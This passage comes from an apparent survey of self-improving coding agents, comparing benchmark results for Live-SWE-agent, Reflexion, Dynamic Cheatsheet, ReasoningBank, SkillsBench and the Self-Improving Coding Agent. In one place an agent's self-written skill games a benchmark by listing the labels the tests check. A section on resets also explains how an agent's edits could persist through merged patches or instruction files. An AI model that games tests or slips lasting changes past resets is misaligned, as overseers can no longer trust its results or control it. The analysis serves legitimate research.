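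A SIFT run with o3-mini had a similar early jump. One edit to the starting agent added a tool that finds and runs the project's tests, and an instruction to run them after making changes. The edited agent solved 35.6% of the full Polyglot benchmark, as much as the best of the repeat runs. A descendant kept this edit and added a much larger tool that works out from the test files which functions a solution needs, but it scored 33.8%.

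Both jumps started from deliberately simple agents. To test a better starting point, Ren and colleagues ran ELITE on mini-swe-agent, an established open-source scaffold, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the base model. Ten rounds produced six accepted updates. The table gives success rates in percent; the researchers tested the intermediate versions only on Pro.

| Version | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
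|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 71.7 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| After the first update | 73.3 | – | – |
| After the third update | 80.0 | – | – |
| After the sixth update | 83.3 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| *Total gain in points* | 11.7 | 8.0 | 6.0 |

Here the first update added only one task and most of the gain came later, so this scaffold still had room for improvement even with a strong model. The total gains are seven tasks on Pro, four on Verified and three on Polyglot. All are from a single run, so the true improvement could be much smaller. ELITE received no results from any of the three benchmarks, so all three count as tests on unseen tasks.

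## Live-SWE-agent: tools written in the middle of a task

The coding agents described so far rewrite themselves during development, using practice tasks or reviews of their own code. The agent in *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead edits itself while working on a task. It starts each software issue with only a command line, can write and revise its own tools as it works, and loses them once it submits its patch.

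Xia and colleagues built Live-SWE-agent on mini-SWE-agent, the open-source scaffold that ELITE later improved with Claude Opus 5.5. Mini-SWE-agent has about 100 lines of code and one tool, the bash shell, but it is a strong fixed baseline. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, lists its self-reported score on SWE-bench Verified as at least 74%.

Live-SWE-agent keeps the existing control loop and adds two pieces of text. The first, in the opening prompt, explains how to write a tool as a Python script and run it from the command line. According to these instructions, the agent should create at least a simple file editor, and its tools need not be general. The second, shown after each command's output, reminds the agent to review its work so far and consider whether a new tool would help. If a command prints 10,000 characters or more, the program cuts the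 middle of the output and suggests a narrower command or a tool that shows fewer lines. The agent can use at most 250 steps and $3 per issue.

### One issue from start to finish

Open Library, a book-cataloguing project in SWE-bench Pro, handles records in MARC, a library format that can be binary. The test cases for one issue included binary MARC files, which basic shell commands cannot display legibly. An agent would probably not think to write a MARC reader before finding these files. Xia and colleagues therefore let the agent write tools as the need arises instead of planning them all at the start.

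The agent saved a script, `marc_analyzer.py`, in the machine's temporary folder. The script loads a record with Open Library's parser and prints the language fields, or a notice if the parser finds none. The agent could use it to inspect the test records to understand the bug, then check them again to judge a possible fix. It could also have rewritten the script if the output had been inadequate.

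The agent submits its work by running a command that gathers every new or changed file in the project folder into a patch. The script was outside that folder, so the patch did not include it. Xia and colleagues discard the evolved agent after each task, so the next issue starts from the original prompt with no custom tools. They leave saving its tools to future work.

Many of the tools are less specialized than this one. In a test on 50 tasks, the agent wrote an average of 3.28 tools per task. Common types are editors, file viewers and search scripts, which make up for weaknesses of the shell. For example, the standard `sed` command reports success even if the text it should replace isn't in the file, so the model may carry on as if the edit had worked. The agent's own editor prints a warning in that case. The Darwin machine found a similar text-replacement editor once and kept it, while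 Live-SWE-agent has to write one again for each issue.

### What a rule against lasting edits would allow

Live-SWE-agent edits itself at runtime, but it starts every task with the same prompt, reminder and control code, all written by people. A developer could release this scaffold and forbid any lasting edits to it without losing whatever performance tool creation adds.

A ban on the scripts as well would be hard to enforce. Mini-SWE-agent's prompt already recommends writing a script to reproduce the bug, and such a script differs from a tool only in its purpose. Any agent that can write and run code can write a helper program, so an effective ban would have to remove the shell, and the agent would lose most of its usefulness without it.

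It is more practical to reset the agent between tasks than to stop it from writing scripts. If developers restore its prompt, files and memory from a fixed copy before each task, the scripts it wrote during earlier tasks disappear.

An agent's changes could survive this reset through the patch. The submission command picks up every new file in the project folder, so a tool saved there would enter the patch. If someone merged the patch, the next agent to work on the project could use the tool. A reviewer would probably delete a stray script, but might miss a small change to a file that later agents read as instructions. The rule would have to treat such files as part of the scaffold.

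Live-SWE-agent stops after 250 steps, but an agent that spent months on a single task could accumulate as many tools as one that kept its tools from one short task to the next. To prevent that, its developers would need to reset it during the task.

### Scores with and without tool creation

The table compares mini-SWE-agent with Live-SWE-agent on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Success rates are in percent and costs are averages per task.

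| Base model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Gain in points | Cost, mini-SWE-agent | Cost, Live-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 59.8 | 63.0 | 3.2 | $0.04 | $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0 | 68.4 | 3.4 | $0.28 | $0.27 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6 | 75.4 | 4.8 | $0.56 | $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | 77.4 | 3.2 | $0.46 | $0.48 |

The four gains are between 16 and 24 tasks out of 500, or 3.2 to 4.8 percentage points. Their standard error depends on how often exactly one of the two agents solves a task. If we assume this happens on 15% of tasks, the standard error is √(0.15/500), or about 1.7 points. Each gain is then roughly two to three standard errors, and all four go in the same direction, so sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain them.

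A difference in set-up is harder to rule out, because Xia and colleagues reused published scores for the baseline. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, a web page that collects benchmark results, lists mini-SWE-agent at 68.4% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 2.2 points below the figure in the table. It lists SWE-agent, a larger scaffold with hand-written viewing and editing tools, at 76.0% with the same model, so a fixed set of tools may do as well as tools made during the task.

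On SWE-bench Pro, Xia and colleagues compared Live-SWE-agent only with SWE-agent. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Live-SWE-agent solved 45.8% of the 731 tasks at $0.73 each, and SWE-agent solved 43.6%. That lead is about one and a half standard errors under the same assumption. The two scaffolds also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tool creation.

The researchers also report that Live-SWE-agent solved 65.0% of the 60 Verified tasks on which the Huxley machine had reached 56.7%. Most of this lead could come from the starting scaffold. The Huxley machine began with an agent that solved 40.0% of those tasks, while mini-SWE-agent solves almost 60% of the full benchmark with GPT-5 Mini before it makes any tools.

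### Weaker base models

Xia and colleagues tried more models on a random sample of 50 Verified tasks.

| Base model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 44 | 14 | −30 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 60 | 58 | −2 |
| GPT-5 | 60 | 68 | +8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62 | 76 | +14 |

Two other Claude models gained four and six points. With 50 tasks, the standard error of such a difference is at least five points, so most of these changes could be chance. GPT-5 Mini solved one fewer task on these 50 but 16 more on the full benchmark, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's gain was almost three times as large on these 50 tasks as on the full benchmark.

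The 30-point loss with GPT-5 Nano is too large to be noise. The researchers found in the logs that this model failed to understand the purpose of making tools and often got stuck in a loop. They conclude that stronger models benefit more. The gap between Nano and the other models supports this, but on the full benchmark the weakest and strongest of the four models both gained 3.2 points.

Weak models can still benefit from tools that someone else has made. CAIS tested OpenAI models on SWE-bench Pro in a scaffold with only a command line and in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding agent. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 Nano, scored 37.4% with only the command line and 52.1% in Codex CLI, while the full GPT-5.4 went from 50.5% to 54.7%. The smaller model gained more, which is the reverse of what Xia and colleagues found for self-made tools. However, Codex CLI differs from the other scaffold in more than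 its tools, and OpenAI may have tuned the models to it.

Live-SWE-agent also used the 50-task sample to separate the effects of the two added texts. With only the new instructions in the opening prompt, Claude 4.5 Sonnet made 2.92 tools per task and solved 64% of tasks, one task more than without them. Adding the reminder increased the number of tools only slightly, to 3.28, but raised the success rate to 76%. If that 12-point rise is real, some of it may come from making the model stop and review its work. A reminder that did not mention tools would have tested this.

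### Tests by other teams in 2026

Two teams have since used both agents as baselines for their own methods, and neither found a consistent gain from tool creation. In *SWE-Doctor*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the two agents with five newer models on 436 bug-fixing tasks from Verified and 107 from the Python projects in Pro. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Base model | Verified, mini | Verified, Live | Change | Pro, mini | Pro, Live | Change |
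|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8 | 72.5 | −4.3 | 55.1 | 57.9 | +2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67.4 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 44.9 | 40.2 | −4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.6 | 74.3 | +0.7 | 45.8 | 51.4 | +5.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75.2 | 72.2 | −3.0 | 57.9 | 52.3 | −5.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 75.5 | 72.7 | −2.8 | 48.6 | 55.1 | +6.5 |
| *Average* | 73.7 | 71.8 | −1.9 | 50.5 | 51.4 | +0.9 |

Scores on Pro changed by three to seven tasks in either direction. Each change has a standard error of about four points, so the changes are consistent with no effect. On Verified, the average change is slightly negative. Live-SWE-agent was a little cheaper per task, at $0.40 compared with $0.52 on Pro and $0.22 compared with $0.23 on Verified. A script that replaces several commands can save model calls even if the agent doesn't solve more issues.

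In *AgentSPEX*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two agents on all 500 Verified tasks. With Claude Opus 4.5, mini-SWE-agent scored 76.8% and Live-SWE-agent 78.0%, although the 78.0% is partly based on a score that Live-SWE-agent's developers had published. With Opus 4.6, mini-SWE-agent scored 75.6% and Live-SWE-agent 71.2%, or 22 fewer tasks.

Across the two studies, tool creation raised the Verified score for two models, made no difference for one and lowered it for four. Both teams wanted their own methods to win, but they had little reason to favour one baseline over the other. Guo and colleagues ran both agents themselves with the same models, which makes their comparison more reliable than one that takes baseline scores from elsewhere. The original gain of three to five points may have been real for 2025 models, but it is not a safe estimate for newer ones.

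One possible reason is that newer models need less help with the shell. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), a benchmark of kernel crashes, the results with Gemini 3 Pro were about as good for mini-SWE-agent as for SWE-agent and OpenHands, which come with more tools. If ready-made tools add little for a strong model, writing an editor at the start of every task may just use up steps.

Other changes have raised scores more. In CAIS's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 56.7% of SWE-bench Pro with only a command line, almost 11 points above Live-SWE-agent's score with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Guo and colleagues kept mini-SWE-agent's code and gave the agent extra information from generated tests and a debugger. Their system averaged 59.4% on the Pro tasks, 8.9 points above mini-SWE-agent alone, at $0.64 per task. They tested their own method, so the result needs independent testing. However, people designed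 the workflow, and it can run in a frozen scaffold.

### Keeping tools for later tasks

Xia and colleagues suggest saving useful tools and insights and loading them in later tasks. They did not test this, so none of their scores include a gain from reuse.

The Live-SWE-agent paper's analysis of the tools indicates which ones might be worth saving. It represents each script's content as a list of numbers and plots similar scripts close together. Some kinds of tool recurred across the 11 projects in SWE-bench Pro, and the agent's developers could include good versions in the next release. Open Library's tools formed a separate cluster because of its unusual data. A saved MARC reader would mainly help an agent that kept returning to that project, and a maintainer there could also review the script and add it to the code. In both cases, letting the agent save its own tools would mostly make them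 available sooner.

A fault in a saved tool can also affect every later task that uses it, whereas a fault in a throwaway script affects only one. Xia and colleagues add that too many tools can overwhelm or mislead the model, so someone would have to prune a growing collection.

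## Reflections and instructions that agents write for themselves

Live-SWE-agent loses its scripts at the end of each task. An agent can also write itself notes in ordinary text, such as an account of what went wrong or a list of methods that worked. It may use a note only for the next attempt at the same task, carry it to later tasks, or save it in a file that it loads every time.

### Retrying a task after a reflection

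In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent attempts a task and an evaluator judges the attempt. After a failure, a language model writes a short explanation of what went wrong, and the agent reads it before trying again. The agent keeps at most its last three explanations.

One task in ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent picked up a mug from a desk that also held a lamp, walked to a second desk, and tried twice to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, the agent wrote that the lamp was on the first desk and that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. On the next attempt it went straight to the first desk and succeeded.

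With GPT-3 as the base model, the agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks (97%) within 12 attempts, 22 percentage points more than when it retried without reflections. On 100 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, reflection raised GPT-4's accuracy from 39% to 51% when the model had to search for the articles itself.

In both tests, the agent had reliable information about when to stop. The game signals when a task is complete. For HotpotQA, the program compared each answer with the reference answer and retried only the wrong ones. A deployed agent rarely has a completion signal or reference answers.

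The programming benchmarks were closer to ordinary use because the model wrote up to six tests of its own and reflected when its code failed them. On HumanEval, a set of short Python functions, accuracy rose from 80.1% to 91.0%. On MBPP, a similar set, it fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. The quality of the model's tests probably explains the difference. Solutions that passed them were wrong 1.4% of the time on HumanEval and 16.3% of the time on MBPP, so on MBPP the agent often stopped before its code was correct.

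Shinn and colleagues tested the separate effects of tests and reflections on 50 hard Rust problems. GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt, 60% with tests alone, 52% with reflections alone, and 68% with both. The 68% and 52% results each differ from the single-attempt result by only four problems, but the order makes sense because, without test results, the agent could not recognise a correct solution and kept editing it.

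Reflection also did not help on WebShop, a simulated online store. The researchers stopped after four attempts at 100 shopping requests. The agent's reflections were too vague to suggest better searches.

These scores come from 2023 models, so they are out of date. The method can still be used with a frozen scaffold if developers clear the reflections after each task.

### Retries without a correctness signal

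Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested how much such retries depend on knowing the right answer. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the program checked each answer against the correct one and stopped once they matched. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to change its answer. The table gives percent accuracy.

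| Base model | Benchmark | First answer | Retries with correct-answer check | Two retries without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Retries raised every score with the check and lowered every score without it. The check keeps correct answers from being changed, so accuracy cannot fall, and even guessing would raise it. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so after one wrong answer, two random guesses among the other four would find the right one half the time. That would lift GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, only 1.8 points below its actual score with the check. The same guessing would give GPT-4 91.0%, more than it achieved by reviewing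 its answers.

Without the check, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K questions. Its revisions turned right answers wrong more often than they turned wrong answers right. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. The wording of the review prompt also affected the results, but none of the three wordings produced a gain. With the mildest, GPT-4-Turbo lost only half a point, or one question in 200, on each of two benchmarks.

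Some earlier gains from self-correction came from a poor first prompt. Self-Refine, the critique-and-revise loop that Hu and colleagues used as a baseline, raised scores from 44.0% to 67.0% on the task of writing a text that includes a given list of concepts. Its review prompt described the requirements more fully than its first prompt. When Huang and colleagues moved that information into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% without any revision, and revising lowered the score to 75.1%.

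These results come from reasoning questions and models from 2023. They do not rule out useful self-review by newer models, which often check their work before they answer, or by coding agents, which can run the program. They also do not show whether retrying after reflection is better than making another independent attempt at the same cost.

### Notes carried from one task to the next

A reflection on one task may also help with the next one. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), a model works through a series of problems and maintains one running sheet of methods, warnings and pieces of code. For problem xᵢ and current sheet Mᵢ, the simpler version first writes an answer and then updates the sheet:

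yᵢ = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ) and Mᵢ₊₁ = Cur(Mᵢ, xᵢ, yᵢ).

Gen and Cur are the same base model with different prompts. Cur is not given the correct answers, so it must judge whether a solution worked. It can add, rewrite or delete entries. Another version looks up the three most similar earlier problems and updates the sheet before it answers.

The most useful note in these experiments was a short program. GPT-4o solved 10% of 100 Game of 24 puzzles with an ordinary prompt. When it could save notes to the sheet, it wrote a Python program early in the series to try the possible combinations and reused it for later puzzles. It scored 99% this way, compared with 19% when it had the same instructions but an empty sheet, so the saved notes account for 80 of the 89 points gained.

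Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose only from 12% to 14% on the same puzzles. It kept doing the arithmetic by hand and never saved a general method. Both models improved from about 50% to at least 98% on a similar exercise, filling in the missing operators in an equation.

Results were mixed on less repetitive problems. Claude's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 23% to 50%, or from about seven of the 30 questions to 15. It gained about nine percentage points on a hard subset of GPQA and up to eight on professional-level physics and engineering questions. Smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini gained little. They solved too few problems to collect good methods, and their sheets filled up with flawed ones.

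Developers could get the largest of these gains without runtime self-editing. Gödel Agent found the same kind of search program for the Game of 24 during development, and a team that tried a few puzzles before release could put the program in a frozen prompt. ACE, a later method in the same line of work, can build its notes both before release and during use.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to agents that operate websites. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded, again without a reference answer. It then writes several notes, each with a title, a one-sentence description and advice. The advice is a strategy if the task succeeded and a warning if it failed. Before the next task, the program finds the notes from the most similar past tasks and adds them to the agent's instructions.

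The main test was WebArena, which simulates sites such as a shop, a discussion forum and a code-hosting service. The table compares ReasoningBank with an agent that has no memory and with agents that use two older kinds of memory. Synapse stores full records of past tasks, and AWM stores step-by-step routines from successful ones. The last two columns give the average number of actions per task, and the other figures are percentages of 684 tasks.

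| Base model | No memory | Synapse | AWM | ReasoningBank | Actions, no memory | Actions, ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 | 9.7 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 | 8.8 | 7.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 | 8.0 | 7.3 |

ReasoningBank gained 4.6 to 8.3 points. If the notes change the result on a fifth of the tasks, the standard error is about 1.7 points, so even the smallest gain is unlikely to be sampling noise. That standard error is somewhat too low, because each result depends on the notes from earlier tasks. The agent also needed fewer actions, but the counts leave out the model calls that judge the tasks and write the notes.

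Other notes made agents perform worse. AWM lowered Claude's success rate by 0.9 points and raised its average number of actions from 8.0 to 8.9. On the 29 tasks that involve more than one site, Gemini 2.5 Flash's successes fell from three to one with AWM. A routine recorded on one site may mislead an agent that has to combine several, though a difference of two tasks is weak evidence. Ouyang and colleagues argue that memory should hold general strategies and lessons from failure, and their results fit that view.

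These gains are better evidence that agents can learn after deployment than the gains on the Game of 24, because a developer may not know in advance which sites a customer uses. But WebArena uses the same few sites throughout, and an agent's notes would help much less if every task involved a new site.

### Skills written by agents and by people

Many agents now load standing instructions from files. A *skill* is a folder that an agent can open when a task calls for it. It contains an instruction file and sometimes scripts or reference material. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without human-written skills on 87 tasks, such as analysing financial filings and repairing software. Automatic tests mark each result as pass or fail.

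Another test covered skills that three agents wrote for themselves. In one session, the agent read the task and wrote a skill without solving it. A fresh session then attempted the task with only that skill. The table gives pass rates in percent over three attempts per task.

| Agent and base model | No skill | Self-written skill | Human-written skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
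| Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Human-written skills raised the agents' scores by 18 to 25 points, while self-written skills lowered them by 8 to 12. With human-written skills, the average cost per attempt fell slightly for Codex, from $3.08 to $2.99, and rose for Claude Code, from $5.21 to $6.74. Gemini CLI used 66% more tokens with them. Li and colleagues don't report the cost of using self-written skills, which also includes the session spent writing them.

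The human figures partly reflect how the researchers chose the tasks and skills. They required tasks to be much easier with a skill and rejected those where it made no difference. They also took skills from the top quarter of a quality scale. A typical skill would help less on a typical task.

Human-written skills helped most where they supplied specialist knowledge. In one task, the agent has to find river stations at risk of flooding. Across 18 combinations of agent and model, 1.9% of attempts passed without a skill. With a skill that named the statistical distribution the US Geological Survey uses for floods and the functions that compute it, 68.5% passed. A model that does not think of this method when solving the task will probably not think of it when writing a skill either.

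The losses from self-written skills are harder to interpret. Among the few runs that Li and colleagues examined in detail, the agent never opened or mentioned the skill in 10 of 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs. An unread file cannot make an agent fail, so much of the 11-point loss for these two agents may come from another difference in the set-up. Missing runs could explain at most 1.1 points of the loss for Codex and 3.1 for Gemini CLI.

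With Claude Code, the writing and solving sessions ran one after the other in the same trial, and the writing sometimes used up the effort meant for the task. In one case, the writing session made a correct 3D file but stored it in a temporary folder because it was instructed not to solve the task. The trial ended before the solving session produced anything.

*SoK* (2026) summarises an earlier version of the benchmark, in which the average loss was only 1.3 points across several combinations of agent and model. The tests all show that self-written skills of this kind don't help, but the size of the harm is uncertain.

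Some of the notes were bad. For a task that asked for an object's mass from a 3D scan, the self-written skill contained a "critical gotcha" that the coordinates were in millimetres, and a script that converted them. Both solving sessions ran the script without questioning it and submitted a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand, although every other step was correct. The human-written skill included a warning against this assumption. However, the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too. A clearer case is a task on measuring vital signs by radar, where the agent's skill left out a cross-check that the human-written skill included, and its limits for a plausible result were too loose to catch its own error.

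The clearest success of a self-written skill came from a kind of cheating. The agent's skill for repairing an unstable web page listed the exact components at fault and every label that the tests would check. Sessions that used the skill passed every time, but it would be useless on another page.

### Repository instructions for coding agents

Coding agents often read a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which describes a software project and how to work on it. More than 60,000 public projects include one, and several agents have a command that writes it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help.

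The 138 tasks came from 12 less well-known Python projects whose developers had already added such a file. Each of four agents attempted every task once with no file, once with a file the agent had generated, and once with the developers' own file. The table gives the average cost per task in dollars.

| Agent and base model | No file | Model-written file | Developer-written file |
|---|---|---|---|
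| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 1.30 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 Mini | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Model-written files lowered the average success rate by 2 points and developer-written ones raised it by 2.4. Neither change is statistically significant, but the 4.4-point difference between them is (p = 0.038). Costs rose by an average of 23% with model-written files and 19% with developer-written ones. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, where only model-written files were available, success fell by half a point and cost rose by 20%.

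The agents did follow the files. They ran `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the added cost. Most of the files described the project's layout, which an agent can discover by listing the folders, and these descriptions did not help the agents find the relevant code any sooner.

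Using a stronger model to write the files made no consistent difference. Files from GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 raised the two weaker models' success rate by an average of 2 points on SWE-bench Lite and lowered it by 3 on the new tasks, compared with files the weaker models wrote for themselves.

The evaluation may understate the value of these files. Gloaguen and colleagues rewrote each task description to include precise specifications, which leaves less for a project file to add. They also judged success only by whether the tests passed, so a file that made the agent follow the project's style would not improve its score for doing so. The files may not always raise costs either. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites another study in which such files made Codex-family agents more efficient, though that study did not control for how the agent received the text.

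### What makes a note worth keeping

Reliable feedback separates most of the successes from the failures. Each run of the Game of 24 program showed whether it worked, because anyone can check that an expression equals 24. But models wrote their own skills and project files after only reading the task or the code, with no failed attempts to learn from and no results to test their advice against.

Automatically written skills can do much better after they are optimized. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a method that starts from a generic skill and improves it automatically. On SkillsBench, its agent passed 45.5% of attempts with no skill, 42.9% with skills it had written for itself without optimization, 56.4% with human-written skills and 60.7% with the optimized ones. The method's developers ran this comparison, and an independent test might find a smaller lead. Still, the result makes it unlikely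 that skills did poorly elsewhere because models are generally unable to write useful instructions.

Feedback was already a problem for EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. According to the survey by Ren and colleagues, the program's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand.

A good note is useful more often when tasks repeat. A solver for the Game of 24 works on every later puzzle, and advice about a shop's website applies to every later order. A fact from one physics question seldom helps answer the next, which may be why gains were smaller on question sets that cover many topics.

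As notes accumulate, choosing among them becomes a problem. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), agents gained most from human-written skills when instructed to load every one. The benefit dropped substantially when they had to decide which to open, and again when the researchers mixed in irrelevant skills, even with only five skills in total. Gains were also smaller with more skills in SkillsBench, where tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points and tasks with four or more gained 10. The five tasks with the longest instructions gained less than one point, but these were different tasks, so the length of the instructions may not be the cause.

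Dynamic Cheatsheet can delete entries, while ReasoningBank only adds them. On WebArena's site-administration tasks, ReasoningBank had a higher cumulative success rate than the agent without memory, but that series has fewer than 200 tasks. A deployed agent could handle thousands, and its early notes might go out of date when a website changes. Benchmarks for learning over time have begun to appear, such as SkillLearnBench, which *SkillJuror* (2026) lists as a test of continual skill learning.

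A person could also approve each note before the agent uses it. This is practical for most skills, since the median instruction file in Li and colleagues' survey of public skills is about 1,200 tokens long and takes a few minutes to read. But the reviewer has to know the subject. Someone unfamiliar with the 3D scan would probably have approved the note about millimetres.

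## Which changes produce the gains

A self-edited scaffold usually contains several edits by the time it is tested, and they can raise the score for different reasons. In their survey, Ren and colleagues sort edits by whether they change prompts, memory, tools or the whole scaffold. Sorting them by how they help is more useful for estimating what would be lost by freezing a scaffold, because developers can supply some improvements by hand before release.

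### Four kinds of edit

Some edits repair crude tools in the starting agent that hindered the model. The Darwin machine's text-replacement editor is one example, and ELITE's large first update merged several such repairs. Other edits add task-specific instructions, such as the hate-speech criteria that Promptbreeder found for ETHOS.

A third kind of change uses more model calls per task, making several attempts and selecting among them, as the best Darwin agent does. The last kind changes how the agent edits itself, as Gödel Agent's improved error traces do, and raises scores only through later edits. In a coding agent, this kind overlaps with the repairs, because an agent that improves its file editor also uses that editor on its own code. In the Darwin machine, improvements to the editing process accounted for at most 11 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench.

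### The Self-Improving Coding Agent, version by version

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, had an agent edit its own code 15 times and published the scores of every version. The starting agent was more elaborate than the Darwin machine's. It had sub-agents for coding, problem solving and reasoning, plus an overseer, a separate model process that could message the agent or cancel a stuck run. But it could change a file only by overwriting the whole file. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran most of the system and o3-mini ran the reasoning sub-agent.

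In each round, the best agent so far reads the archive of earlier versions, chooses an improvement and adds it to its own code. "Best" means the highest utility,

U = 0.5p + 0.25(1 − min(1, c/10)) + 0.25(1 − min(1, t/300)),

where p is the benchmark score from 0 to 1, c the cost per task in dollars and t the time in seconds. The program stops a task after 300 seconds and halves its utility.

The benchmarks were 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 50 competitive-programming questions from LiveCodeBench, and two tests made for the experiment. In one, the agent reproduces a real file change, and in the other it finds where code defines a given name. Scores are in percent, and cost and time are averages over all four benchmarks.

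| Version | File editing | Finding definitions | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | Cost | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 | 35 | 17 | 65 | $1.91 | 130 |
| 1 | 87 | 32 | 14 | 62 | $1.71 | 124 |
| 2 | 92 | 31 | 17 | 58 | $2.45 | 151 |
| 3 | 82 | 33 | 22 | 64 | $1.84 | 127 |
| 4 | 88 | 31 | 38 | 54 | $2.70 | 148 |
| 5 | 89 | 31 | 30 | 59 | $2.17 | 135 |
| 6 | 96 | 31 | 37 | 64 | $2.21 | 134 |
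| 7 | 92 | 35 | 33 | 58 | $2.15 | 135 |
| 8 | 93 | 33 | 27 | 64 | $2.03 | 129 |
| 9 | 88 | 40 | 47 | 61 | $2.03 | 126 |
| 10 | 87 | 41 | 46 | 66 | $1.77 | 107 |
| 11 | 89 | 43 | 44 | 70 | $2.25 | 130 |
| 12 | 91 | 38 | 44 | 64 | $1.58 | 104 |
| 13 | 86 | 40 | 27 | 61 | $1.66 | 113 |
| 14 | 94 | 34 | 53 | 67 | $2.20 | 117 |
| 15 | 91 | 40 | 51 | 71 | $1.70 | 115 |

The agent soon wrote tools that edit part of a file, and its file-editing score rose from 82% to 92% in two rounds. Its SWE-bench score was still 17% at that point. In round 9 it added a tool that finds definitions by parsing Python code into a syntax tree. The score for finding definitions rose from 33% to 40%, and the SWE-bench score from 27% to 47%.

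That 20-point jump overstates the tool's effect, because version 9 was probably built from version 6, not version 8. Each round starts from the version with the highest utility, and a rough calculation from the table's averages, ignoring the timeout penalty, puts version 6 first at that stage. Version 6 had solved 37% of tasks, so version 9 gained about 10 points over it, or five tasks. Similarly, version 14 scored 26 points above version 13 but only nine above version 12, its likely parent.

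Each SWE-bench score also has a standard error of up to seven percentage points, and the headline 53% is the highest of 16 scores. Scoring 50 tasks once each can give only even percentages, but more than half of the scores are odd, so some attempts were probably lost or repeated.

Faster tools are a better explanation for the gain than extra attempts, which are unlikely because the last version cost slightly less per task than the first and finished sooner. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the five-minute limit may have lowered the starting score, and that much of the early improvement came from faster file editing and lower costs. A longer time limit might have produced part of the same gain even if the agent had not edited itself.

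The agent improved only marginally in a separate run on AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, a hard subset of GPQA, even though it added aids such as a symbolic calculator, a geometry specialist and an independent checker. The starting agent averaged 76% on the two benchmarks, while o3-mini alone, at high reasoning effort, scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA Diamond. In many runs the main agent passed the question to its o3-mini sub-agent. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some added reasoning steps interrupted a model already trained to reason and lowered its score.

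Early ideas also influenced later ones. A run that began with a poor idea, such as caching open files, tended to produce variations on it, so the edits in any one run are a narrow sample of what the method could find.

### Prompts first, then the arrangement of agents

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Design*, optimized prompts and the arrangement of agents in separate stages. They first optimized the instructions and worked examples in a single agent's prompt. Next they optimized the prompts of several small groups, such as two solvers and a debater, and kept the best group. They then searched for a larger arrangement built from these groups, and finally optimized all its prompts together. The base model was Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table gives percentages, except for HotpotQA, where the score is F1. The average covers eight benchmarks of reasoning, reading and coding.

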